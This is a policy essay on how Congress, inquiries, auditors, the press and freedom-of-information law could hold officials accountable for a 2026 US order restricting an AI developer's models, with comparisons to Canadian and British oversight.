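Kessler's explanation for the lack of an interagency review was also incomplete. He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments must review licence applications but need not approve "is informed" letters. But the four House members had cited the section of the export control act on emerging technologies, which they read as requiring interagency consultation and public notice before Commerce can control such a technology. Lutnick had relied on that section, so the usual practice for "is informed" letters does not show that he complied with it.

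In the most revealing exchange, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignored the process in the June executive order, and that companies now knew this. That process is supposed to be voluntary. A judge deciding only whether Lutnick's letter was legal might never have heard a senior official link the voluntary process to export controls. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler also presented the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government.

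The public learned something new at the hearing, and an official gave reasons, though thin ones. Individual members also passed judgement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all. But a budget hearing does not produce a finding, and the controls had ended two weeks earlier. The members did have one possible sanction. Kessler wanted to raise his enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and Congress could make some of that money conditional on a full account of the June order.

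On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent six senior officials nine questions and gave them 30 days to reply (Senate letter, 2026). They asked how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable flaw or an unacceptable capability, and how a company could present evidence in its defence. They also asked what authority officials have to informally press a developer to change a model while raising the prospect of export controls, and what records they keep of doing so. Courts rarely examine such conversations because there is no order to challenge. The senators also asked whether sudden restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, which a judge would not decide.

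CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* reported that none of the recipients immediately responded to a press request for comment, and no public reply to the senators seems to have followed. The White House had still not published its testing framework when the senators' deadline passed in early September. The senators had called the process "opaque" and "ad hoc" without first getting an explanation, so they reached the third step of accountability, judgment, without the second, explanation. Their letter was also easier to dismiss than the June letter because no Republican had signed it.

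### The power to insist on an answer

In Congress, committee chairs from the majority party control most subpoenas. House Democrats who wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath in August needed the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange it, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026).

An exception in export control law requires Commerce to hand over information obtained under the export rules if the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee asks for it. Senator Elizabeth Warren used this provision on 23 July to demand papers about AI chips reaching China (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). She or Meeks could have made the same demand about Anthropic. Commerce might have argued that the provision covers only what companies submit, not its own internal advice, but Congress would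 have learned more from even a partial file than it did from the two letters.

Warren wrote again six days later about delays at the bureau. She did not ask about the June order in her Senate Banking Committee letter (2026), but the letter put the average time for an export licence at 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Lutnick's order formally left Anthropic free to apply for a licence. At the 2025 average, an application filed that evening would have been decided in mid-August. Readers could not learn this from the order alone, which is a good reason to have reviewers who look at a department's whole caseload.

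Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027. In *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster expects subpoenas early in the year and puts Meeks in line to chair the committee that questioned Kessler. It warns that subpoenas are hard to enforce, so committees usually bargain for what they want. The firm's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Justice Department issued a memo over the summer stating that some presidential communications with private parties could be shielded from Congress. The White House might use the memo to withhold any record of the president's contacts with Amazon, though the memo less obviously protects a call to the Treasury Secretary.

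It is uncertain how much attention the June order will get. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), a tracker of the investigations lawmakers have promised, quotes the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, pledging to investigate "corrupt abuse of power by Howard Lutnick and the Department of Commerce", but he was talking about Nvidia and chip exports. An investigation run entirely by the president's opponents would also convince few people who did not already agree with it. The bipartisan questions of 18 June, which two Republicans helped write, would be a better starting point.

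### How often Congress has ended an emergency

Legislatures can question an executive decision more easily than they can cancel it. The best evidence on cancellation comes from the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which Congress passed because emergency powers were staying in force for years without review. After a president declares a national emergency, each chamber must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it, and special procedures are supposed to stop congressional leaders from blocking a vote on a resolution to end it.

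As of February 2025, Congress had never used the National Emergencies Act to end an emergency that a president was determined to keep. Its members had submitted 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and Congress had taken some action on 13 of them, but only one had become law, according to *National Emergencies Act*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Greene, 2025). That resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, after President Joe Biden had already announced that he would end it in May.

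The National Emergencies Act originally let the two chambers of Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto, so ending an emergency against a president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to fund a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. The watchdog group POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* counts more than 40 emergencies still running, the oldest from 1979.

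This record looks slightly worse than it is, because many of those emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments or terrorist groups, and most members of Congress don't want to end them. But the act has also failed on issues where members did object. In February 2026 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. PBS's *House rebukes Trump's tariffs on Canada, passes SAVE Act* (2026) described the vote as a "largely symbolic" rebuke. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* presents it as an example of why Congress struggles to constrain presidents. The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs later that month.

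Even this weak procedure did not apply to Anthropic, because export control law lets Commerce act without a declared emergency. To cancel Lutnick's order, Congress would have had to pass an ordinary law within 18 days and either get Trump to sign it or override his veto.

Reformers want emergencies to lapse unless Congress approves them. Under a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, both chambers would have to vote for approval within 20 session days. A related proposal, the *Article One Act* (2026), would also restrict a president's ability to redeclare an emergency that Congress had declined to approve. Requiring a vote is a good way to prevent emergencies from lasting for decades, but it would do little about short ones. Congress usually takes more than a month to sit for 20 days, so a similar rule for AI orders would have let the June controls begin and end without a vote.

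### Reviewers with a permanent mandate

A standing reviewer can act without waiting for a complaint or a majority vote. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with a staff of inspectors, oversees how more than 600 public bodies use surveillance powers. The commissioner's office must approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has signed them, and its inspectors later check how the agencies used them. Such a body is essential when the people affected are in no position to object, such as someone who cannot sue over a phone tap because it is secret.

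In 2019 the commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, found that MI5, the domestic security service, had handled intercepted data in an "undoubtedly unlawful" way. He could do more than publish a criticism, because MI5 needed his office's approval for new warrants. He demanded improvements and sent inspectors back to check them. But routine inspections had missed the problem for years. Fulford learned of it because MI5 told him, and a tribunal later found that serious failings went back to 2014.

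An audit by the US Justice Department's inspector general was more successful at finding problems. In 2020 his staff sampled 29 FBI applications for secret surveillance warrants and looked for the evidence behind each factual claim. The FBI could not produce the original files for four. The auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all the other 25, an average of about 20 per application. The department later judged only two of the errors to be material and maintained that the warrants were valid, so the total exaggerates the harm. Still, judges had approved the applications one at a time without anyone noticing how widespread the carelessness was.

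A reviewer of this kind for AI would receive a copy of every order and informal request that officials make to a developer. Over a few years, it could compare how the government had treated companies whose models posed similar risks. Unequal treatment is some of the best evidence of a grudge, but the public currently has only fragments of that evidence. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic received an order, OpenAI received a request and Google seems to have received neither. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but a reviewer with access to the files could at least ask officials why they treated each one differently.

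Reviewers inside the executive branch risk being fired, as more than a dozen inspectors general were by Trump in January 2025. A state government can offer a second opinion that the president has no power to block. On 30 March 2026, four weeks after the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26*. It instructs the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal label of this kind. If the officer finds the label improper, the state's purchasing departments must issue guidance so that California agencies can easily keep buying from the company.

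This is a real consequence, since California is a large customer, but the scheme has gaps. Newsom's order covers "new" designations, which may leave out the one that apparently prompted it. It sets no deadline and does not define "improper". The officer also works for a governor who is one of Trump's main opponents, so companies and courts may give the officer's verdict little weight unless the reasons are public. The review covers only purchasing. California cannot permit a company to serve a model that a federal export order forbids, so the scheme would not have helped anyone who lost access to Fable in June.

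### Canada's compulsory inquiry

Canada goes further than Britain or the United States, because its law obliges a government to set up an inquiry every time it declares an emergency. Parliament passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, which the government had used in 1970 to detain hundreds of people in Quebec without charge. For a public order emergency, the act sets out a series of reviews:

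- Ministers must ask both houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration within seven sitting days, and must explain their reasons. Either house can end the emergency by voting against it.
- The declaration expires after 30 days unless the government extends it, and Parliament has to confirm any extension.
- A committee drawn from both houses examines how the government uses its powers.
- The government must open an inquiry within 60 days of the end of the emergency.
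- The inquiry's report must reach Parliament within 360 days of the end of the emergency.

The government first used the act on 14 February 2022, against protesters who had occupied central Ottawa with trucks and blocked border crossings over COVID-19 rules. Police could clear the protest area, and banks could freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency declaration by 185 votes to 151. The government withdrew it on 23 February, before the Senate voted. The emergency lasted nine days, half as long as the controls on Anthropic's models, but the act still required an inquiry.

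Paul Rouleau, an appeal court judge, led the inquiry. He heard more than 70 witnesses in public, including Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, and saw confidential papers that ministers had used in Cabinet. He reported on 17 February 2023, 359 days after the emergency ended. Rouleau reluctantly concluded that the government had met the act's very high threshold. He did not find the factual basis overwhelming and accepted that reasonable people could disagree with him. He also criticised the police, and faulted the government for giving people no clear way to get their accounts unfrozen.

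The government under review chooses the commissioner and writes the terms of the inquiry, which is a serious flaw in the system. In 2022 ministers directed much of Rouleau's attention to the protesters, including their funding and the role of misinformation. They also refused to release the legal advice they had relied on, so Rouleau had to judge without it whether they had reasonably believed the test was met.

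The courts then reached the opposite conclusion. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and that some of the measures violated the rights to free expression and protection from unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the decision in January 2026, almost four years after the emergency.

Rouleau and the judges mostly agreed about what had happened in Ottawa and at the border, but disagreed about the law. The act requires a threat to the security of Canada, defined by reference to serious violence, and applies only if ordinary laws cannot deal with the situation. Rouleau gave ministers considerable room to decide that the protests might turn violent. Mosley read the test strictly, and held that economic disruption was not enough and that the police still had other powers.

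The courts have the authority to decide whether the declaration was lawful, and the next Canadian cabinet has to follow their reading. Rouleau was careful to say that he was not deciding a legal case. His report is the better source on what ministers knew and why they acted, because he watched them answer questions under oath, while Mosley worked mainly from documents. The two are also closer than their conclusions suggest, because Mosley acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight and might have agreed with the ministers if he had been at the table. One can consistently believe that the ministers broke the law and that they acted in good faith.

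The same could happen with the June order. A court might decide that access to a hosted model is not an export, while an inquiry might find that the jailbreak was dangerous and that officials were right to worry. Both could be correct, in which case Congress should write a better law and neither side should quote one review as if it refuted the other.

### How to investigate an AI shutdown

An inquiry into the June order would still be worth holding. It would first need to secure the evidence: the original version of Fable with its filters, Amazon's report and the prompts behind it, and the government's records of the decision. Morrison Foerster points out that incoming committee chairs can send preservation requests before they take office. They have good reason to do so here, because staff leave and companies retire old versions of their software.

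Engineers should then repeat Amazon's test to establish how reliably the method worked, what it let an attacker do, and whether weaker public models could do the same. Anthropic has published its own answers, but an inquiry should not simply adopt them. The engineers should also push the method further than Amazon did, because a technique that quickly exposes minor flaws might expose worse ones given more time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the right skills, but it belongs to the department under investigation, so somebody else should lead this work.

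The inquiry should ask officials which milder measures they considered on that Friday and why they rejected them. It should question Anthropic just as hard. David Sacks claimed that the company's chief executive refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An inquiry could put that claim to both men and find out how quickly Anthropic could have built its new filter if it had started on Thursday night. A court would have less reason to examine the company's response, because it would be judging the government's conduct, not the company's.

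Hindsight can distort any such inquiry. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave two groups the same evidence about a city's flood risk. In the group that judged the decision in advance, 24% thought the risk was high enough to require the city to pay for a precaution. In the group that was told a flood had since happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution.

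Hindsight probably biases judgments of the June order against the officials. Nobody has reported a major attack using the jailbreak, so the shutdown is easy to dismiss as an overreaction. If criminals had used Fable to disable a hospital that weekend, many of the same critics would be asking why the government had waited until Friday evening. An inquiry can reduce this bias by asking separately whether the order was reasonable given what officials knew at 5:21 p.m. and whether the danger was as serious as they believed. It could also give the original report, with the companies' names removed, to security specialists who had not followed the case, and ask what they would have advised.

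The findings have to be public, with any secret material in an annex for cleared members of both parties. Canada's limit of 360 days is too long for the technical part, since officials may face a similar jailbreak in another model within weeks. A first report on the test results could come out after about 90 days, and an account of who made which decisions could come later. Officials should then have a fixed period to accept each recommendation or explain why they reject it. Publication would also help officials if the evidence supported their decision.

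### The case for a permanent agency

An inquiry starts from scratch each time, but the AI security agency Rasser proposes would already have test results for the model in question. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation gives some idea of what such an agency could do. According to Rasser, it has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five leading developers. It has done this with roughly 30 staff and about $30 million in total since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

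Rasser cites an estimate of $84 million a year for a properly equipped centre, and other proposals come to $100 million. Both sums are small by federal standards, since the increase Kessler requested for export enforcement alone was $179 million. Recruitment may be harder than funding, because the people who can evaluate a frontier model can earn far more at the company that built it. Rasser would exempt the agency from normal civil service pay scales and borrow specialists from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories.

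A shortage of staff would weaken the agency under both Rasser's plan and OpenAI's, because its legal powers depend on finishing work on time. OpenAI published its plan for a federal evaluator in June. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could launch its model if the evaluation ran past a deadline. An overstretched office would therefore not delay releases under OpenAI's plan, and under Rasser's its emergency orders would lapse.

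Critics also fear that the companies would capture the agency, so that it served their interests instead of the public's. Khan explains that this could happen without bribery or bad faith, because a body that keeps revising its own standards depends on technical advice, and the most capable adviser will usually be a developer. OpenAI's plan would increase that dependence, because the centre would develop its test methods with the companies it tests.

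Rasser's safeguards include conflict-of-interest rules, a waiting period before officials can take industry jobs, and several accredited evaluators who compete with one another. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would review the agency's work, and the agency would close unless Congress renewed it. Khan doubts the need for a new market in private evaluators, because there are only about five frontier developers and government staff could assess them faster and more independently. That seems right for now, since evaluators with so few possible clients would find it hard to risk upsetting any of them.

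Government staff, however, are more exposed to pressure from the White House, and fixed terms may not protect their leaders. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the director of an agency run by one person. The Accountability Office is safer because it belongs to Congress, but this also prevents it from issuing orders, since the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

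Congress could work within both rulings by dividing the job between an executive agency and the Accountability Office. The agency, whose head the president might be able to fire, would test models and issue emergency orders. It would have to send the Accountability Office its evidence and reasons for every order on the day it acted. The president could still replace the agency's head with someone more compliant, but auditors who do not answer to him would already have the agency's evidence and reasons.

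## Press scrutiny and public disclosure

The Commerce Department did not announce the order it sent to Anthropic in June. People outside the government learned of it from the company and from reporters, and the House members and the customer who later challenged the order relied on their published accounts. No auditor yet has a standing right to see such orders, so for now finding out that one exists depends largely on the press.

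### How each fact came out

| Fact | When it became public | How |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce had restricted both models | 12 June | Axios reported the letter and Anthropic published a statement |
| Amazon had warned officials | By 13 June | Unnamed people told several news outlets |
| The administration's side of the dispute | 13 June | David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, posted on X |
| The order's wording and legal basis | 16 June | Bloomberg published the letter |
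| Approved users could have Mythos 5 back | 26–27 June | Axios quoted Lutnick's second letter |
| The controls had ended | 30 June | Lutnick posted on X and Anthropic published a statement |
| Other departments had not reviewed the order | 14 July | The head of the export bureau answered questions in the House |

Officials volunteered very little about the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official, whom it did not name, confirmed the day after the order that Commerce had sent the letter. On 18 June the government had still offered no official explanation, according to Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (2026). Lutnick had left it to Anthropic to announce the controls, but he announced their end himself, citing an evaluation of "diversion risks" in a post quoted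 in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Hundreds of millions of people could see that Fable had stopped working, so Anthropic had to give its customers an explanation. It could have blamed a technical fault, but it said that the government had ordered the restriction and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. There would have been no letter to leak if Anthropic had given in to the informal demand that Friday afternoon and withdrawn the models "to improve safeguards".

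Duncan recounts that in the weeks before the June order, officials worried about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos. They considered export controls but dropped the idea after Anthropic revoked the company's access. Commerce issued no order, so a court would have had nothing to review. The public knows about the episode only because The Washington Post found out about it.

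A company also chooses which facts to publish. Anthropic did not mention until 30 June that Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, so anyone who relied on its first statement did not know this for as long as the controls lasted. Anthropic also chose the outside expert who reviewed Amazon's report, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

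### What reporters could not establish

The public knows about Amazon's part in the affair mainly from anonymous sources. The Information's *Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* was the first report of calls between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and senior officials. According to GeekWire, it cited two people familiar with the conversations. The Reuters version, which Arab News carried, relied on one source. Readers cannot tell whether the outlets spoke to different people, so the number of reports may make the account look better confirmed than it is.

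Reporters also collected more reasons for the order than officials gave on the record. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists Amazon's warning, fear of cyberattacks and concern that people in China had gained unauthorised access. An unnamed official told The Information that the directive was specific to Anthropic's response to the government's concerns and that other companies were unlikely to face the same controls. In July the head of the export bureau told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks. Both accounts could be true if officials judged the model dangerous and then acted because Anthropic refused to withdraw it. But a refusal doesn't make a model more dangerous, so a reviewer would want to know how much each reason influenced the decision.

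Accounts differ even on the 90-minute deadline. Axios' source at Anthropic described an informal demand at 1 p.m., hours before the legal order. Fortune (2026), which spoke to more than half a dozen people on various sides, attributed the deadline to the Commerce Department. By September, a less accurate version had appeared in a court filing. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for AI records, wrote in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the export bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive, although the directive took effect at once. The government could have prevented this confusion by publishing a one-page chronology.

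Journalists did well to find out so much in a few days. But they could not compel anyone to hand over the test results or the notes of the calls, so they never established who made the final decision or what technical evidence that person had seen.

### How publicity restrains officials

Publicity gives other people the information they need to act. Before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security inferred the most likely statute from news reports that Lutnick had issued the order. Four members of the House sent him questions two days after the text came out. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) examined the legal doubts the next day, and Legion sued on 23 June. Legion might have sued without the text, but it would have had to guess which legal claims to attack.

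Exposure can also change later decisions. Officials who expect the press to publish an order have a reason to check the law and narrow the order before signing it. They may also telephone instead, since a call leaves nothing to publish. Rules that expose only formal orders will therefore push some officials towards informal requests.

The clearest evidence that voters act on exposure comes from Brazil. In 2003 its federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money, and publishing the results. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election in October 2004 in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008). The lottery had put some audits before the vote and others after it, so the two groups were otherwise alike. Where auditors had found two corrupt acts, publishing the report before the vote cut the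 mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, or about 11 points if the municipality had a local radio station. Local radio also improved the re-election chances of mayors whose audits found no corruption, which gives honest officials a reason to want publicity.

James Snyder and David Strömberg studied routine press coverage of members of Congress in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010). The areas where American newspapers sell match some congressional districts well and others badly, mostly because of where towns and roads happen to be. A newspaper whose readers live in one district writes more about that district's representative. Snyder and Strömberg counted articles in 161 newspapers from 1991 to 2002 and used these differences in fit to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of having an interesting politician. Where coverage was thinner, voters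 were less able to name their representative. The representatives testified less often at congressional hearings and voted with their party more often, and their districts received less federal money.

Neither study is about national security. In Brazil, auditors had inspected the accounts, the violations were easy to count, and voters could remove the mayor within months. In June, nobody independent had inspected anything. Lutnick is appointed, the Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, and few people will choose a party because of an 18-day outage. Snyder and Strömberg's findings apply better here, because Congress can question Lutnick. But the representatives they studied were responding to coverage in their own districts, whereas Fable's users were widely spread. Local interest probably helps explain why Sam Liccardo, who represents much of Silicon Valley, was one of the four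 members who wrote to Lutnick.

A third study, *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (2018) by Ruben Durante and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, does concern military decisions. It measured how crowded American evening news was on each day between 2000 and 2011. Israeli attacks on Palestinian targets were more likely just before days when a large, predictable event dominated American news. This pattern appeared for attacks that risked civilian casualties and could be postponed. The finding suggests that security officials care about publicity, but that they may respond by acting when they expect less coverage.

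Lutnick's letter went out on a Friday evening, when news traditionally gets little attention. Amazon had called only the night before, so the timing may not have been meant to avoid coverage. Requiring disclosure on fixed dates would protect against convenient timing and give reporters who are busy on the first day another chance to cover the story.

Publicity can also make officials too eager to act. A minister may fear the headline "Government ignored warning about AI model" more than criticism of an unnecessary shutdown, which most people will soon forget. Once the danger has passed, disclosure rules should therefore cover serious warnings that officials decided not to act on.

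### The export confidentiality rule

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies. The Export Control Reform Act exempts information that the government receives in connection with licence applications, investigations and other operations under the act, unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing it would serve the national interest. Lutnick therefore had the power to publish much of the June file. The rule binds the department, so it doesn't stop a company from publishing a letter it receives.

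The Commerce Department has tried to stretch this exemption. In September 2023 the law firm Husch Blackwell requested the papers behind a decision to restrict its client, the Chinese chipmaker YMTC. The department's export bureau found 553 pages and at first withheld all of them. It later released ten pages in full and 124 with passages blacked out, and then seven more.

In October 2025 Judge John Bates ruled that the bureau had taken "too expansive a view" of the exemption, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). The statute protects information that someone submitted, or that the government obtained, in activities like those it lists, and the bureau had not shown that its internal memoranda contained any. Bates noted that Congress had once declined to exempt everything companies submit, and that the 2018 act calls for a "transparent,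 predictable, and timely" system. He also refused to accept, without an explanation of why, that the papers were classified and that their release would cause "grave damage".

A requester could use this ruling to seek Commerce's own reasons for the June order, since those reasons are not information submitted to the department. It is less clear whether the ruling would help a requester obtain Amazon's warning. Commerce could describe the warning as information obtained for an export control operation, but Amazon went to the Treasury Secretary about a model that was under no export restriction at the time. Bates's reading doesn't bind other judges, and the department could still claim the separate exemption for internal deliberations. Seeking disclosure this way is also slow. Two years after the request, Bates denied both sides a final judgment and did not order the bureau to release anything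 more.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, would keep more information from the public. Subsection (f) exempts nonpublic information that a company submits to the Homeland Security Secretary from all federal, state and local freedom of information laws. The exemption has no time limit and, unlike the export rule, no exception for the national interest. It would cover the reports companies must file within 15 days of learning of an incident, so the public might never see the evidence for an order.

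The bill requires the company to notify users, which would make a shutdown hard to hide, and the exemption in subsection (f) doesn't cover the Secretary's own reasoning. But the report to Congress need not be public. The sponsors could limit the exemption to trade secrets and usable details of security flaws, and make it expire after a year unless the company shows that releasing the information would still cause harm.

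### Sixty pages about the framework

The dispute over the White House's testing framework shows how the information act works when officials resist. The June executive order classified the tests and the threshold for coverage, but it did not classify the framework itself or require anyone to publish it. When Axios asked about it in early August, a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Sources told the Daily Signal that the framework was being withheld for national security and because it was still evolving. The second reason is weak, because governments often publish drafts and amend published rules.

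On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of its participants. It sued on 1 September, after none had produced any records. It argued that winning the case later would be too late for people who had to make decisions now, including California legislators voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

The first release came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, but officials had redacted almost everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from it except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. The nonprofit then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All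 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government now claims that national security classification protects it. That is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August, though long-standing rules allow officials to classify a document after someone has requested it. In its letter, the government warned of "grave damage to national security", nearly the same phrase that Bates had found insufficient by itself. The government may explain the danger more fully if a judge has to rule.

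According to Bot Mutiny, the list of withheld records includes 28 messages to AI companies identifying the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model. All are emails except one Commerce letter, and the earliest dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI began its limited preview. The messages support Sam Altman's statement to his staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. They are hard to reconcile with the White House's insistence that companies needed no permission, although that denial concerned the public launch. The government pointed to only one record for the scheme's legal basis, a draft executive order from May.

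In October, Conner (2026) still could not say in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without those details, companies outside the process cannot tell whether they are complying, and reporters cannot check whether officials have made an exception for a company they favor.

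### When secrecy is justified

Some secrecy protects people. If officials had published the prompts that bypassed Fable's safeguards, attackers could have tried them on other companies' models while Fable was offline, and on Fable after it returned if the new filter had gaps. Publishing evidence about Chinese access might reveal how American intelligence obtained it. Companies may also stop warning the government if each warning becomes a news story.

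These arguments justify withholding particular details. Anthropic revealed the general method on the first evening, writing that it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Bloomberg printed the text of the order four days later. Nobody has reported an attack that either disclosure made possible, so officials could safely have published the order themselves.

Security researchers already delay publishing details of unfixed flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before describing it publicly. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days so users can install it. Publication of a jailbreak is harder to schedule because a method that one company has blocked may still work on another's model, so someone should test the method again before the details are published.

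Officials can also summarise secret material. Since 2015, US law has required the government to review important opinions of its secret surveillance court for release, and to publish a summary of any it cannot release. The same reasoning applies to Lutnick's order, because his view that access to a hosted model counts as an export is a claim about the law that would not help an attacker.

An official who summarizes their own decision may present it too favorably. Reviewers with security clearances could read the full file and state publicly whether the summary is fair. They should include an engineer who can judge the test results and at least one person acceptable to the affected company. Their review is still weaker than open publication, because the public has to trust them and the executive branch can withdraw the reviewers' clearances.

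Protecting companies that report dangers is harder. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to GeekWire, and other firms that called officials may have been competitors. The public needs to know about such interests to judge whether a warning was sincere. Withholding a company's name for a month would let officials deal with the danger first. Once the name is released, a company with a sound warning should be able to defend it.

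### A schedule for disclosure

A statute could require the department that issues an order to publish the following without waiting for a request.

| Deadline | What to publish | What officials may hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | The order's text, legal basis and signatory; the models and users affected; the kind of danger; the end date and how to appeal | Attack methods, unpatched flaws, intelligence sources |
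| 30 days | Who tested the danger, when, and what they found; how the model compared with others; which milder measures officials rejected; which companies urged action and their financial interests; the reviewers' opinion of this summary | Methods that still work, intelligence sources, trade secrets |
| One year | The full test report, internal advice, notes of calls and meetings, and the names of organisations that kept or regained access early | Only passages that a reviewer outside the department finds still dangerous, each with a reason and a new release date |

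Under this schedule, the government would have had to publish Lutnick's letter by the evening of 13 June, three days before Bloomberg did. The summary of the evidence would have been due on 12 July. Two days later, when the House committee questioned the head of the export bureau, its members could have asked about specific tests instead of trying to find out whether anyone had run them. The notes of Amazon's calls would come out in June 2027.

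Informal requests need the same disclosure rules as formal orders, or officials will prefer them. The disclosure deadline should be counted from when an official first asks a developer to restrict a model. If the model is still unannounced, the first notice could wait until the company announces it or 30 days pass, whichever comes first. Orders against individual accounts also need an exception, because a public notice could warn a suspect or expose an innocent customer. The department could publish the number of such orders immediately and give the names only to the reviewers.

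The later deadlines should still apply after a restriction is lifted, since the June controls ended within a month. If the department missed a deadline, auditors at the Government Accountability Office who already had its file could report that publicly. Anyone who had lost access could also ask a court to order publication, without first filing a request and waiting for a refusal.

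## How the chance of detection affects misuse

A disclosure deadline restrains officials only if they expect to be penalised for breaking it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, used a simple economic model in which people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time another way. Offenders in this model have the same basic motives as everyone else, but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

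In its simplest form, the model predicts that an official will misuse a power when

B > p × F

Here B is the benefit to the official, p is the chance of a penalty, and F is the size of the penalty in the same units as B. If punishing a critic is worth 10 to an official and the penalty is 100, the official gains from misuse on average as long as p is below 10%.

For people who are indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity (p × F). A government could halve the chance, double the punishment and deter them just as well. Becker pointed out that this would also be cheaper, because it would take fewer police and judges. This approach would work badly for officials, who usually face a hostile hearing, a smaller budget or a lost job. Threatening them with prison for a wrongful shutdown might lead honest officials to leave a dangerous model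 running. Most of the deterrence therefore has to come from raising the chance of a penalty.

### Four links in a chain

Before an official is penalized, someone outside has to notice the restriction, trace it to the official, show that it was unjustified and act on that finding. The chance of a penalty is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each of the four steps has a 50% chance, the chance of a penalty is only about 6%.

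Suppose an official wants to punish an AI developer for criticising the government. The official could order the developer's model offline worldwide, citing a security threat, or could phone and ask for a one-month delay to its next model, knowing that the developer will keep quiet to stay on good terms. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Invented figures | Worldwide shutdown | Quiet delay |
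|---|---|---|
| Outsiders notice | 100% | 5% |
| They trace it to the official | 90% | 40% |
| They show it was unjustified | 10% | 50% |
| Someone imposes a penalty | 50% | 50% |
| Overall chance of a penalty | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Expected cost, if the penalty is 100 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Benefit to the official | 10 | 2 |

Officials can benefit from both unjustified shutdowns and unjustified delays. It is hard to prove that a shutdown was unjustified, because the official can cite a danger that outsiders cannot test. A delay is easier to condemn once it comes to light, because the official never had to prepare a case for it.

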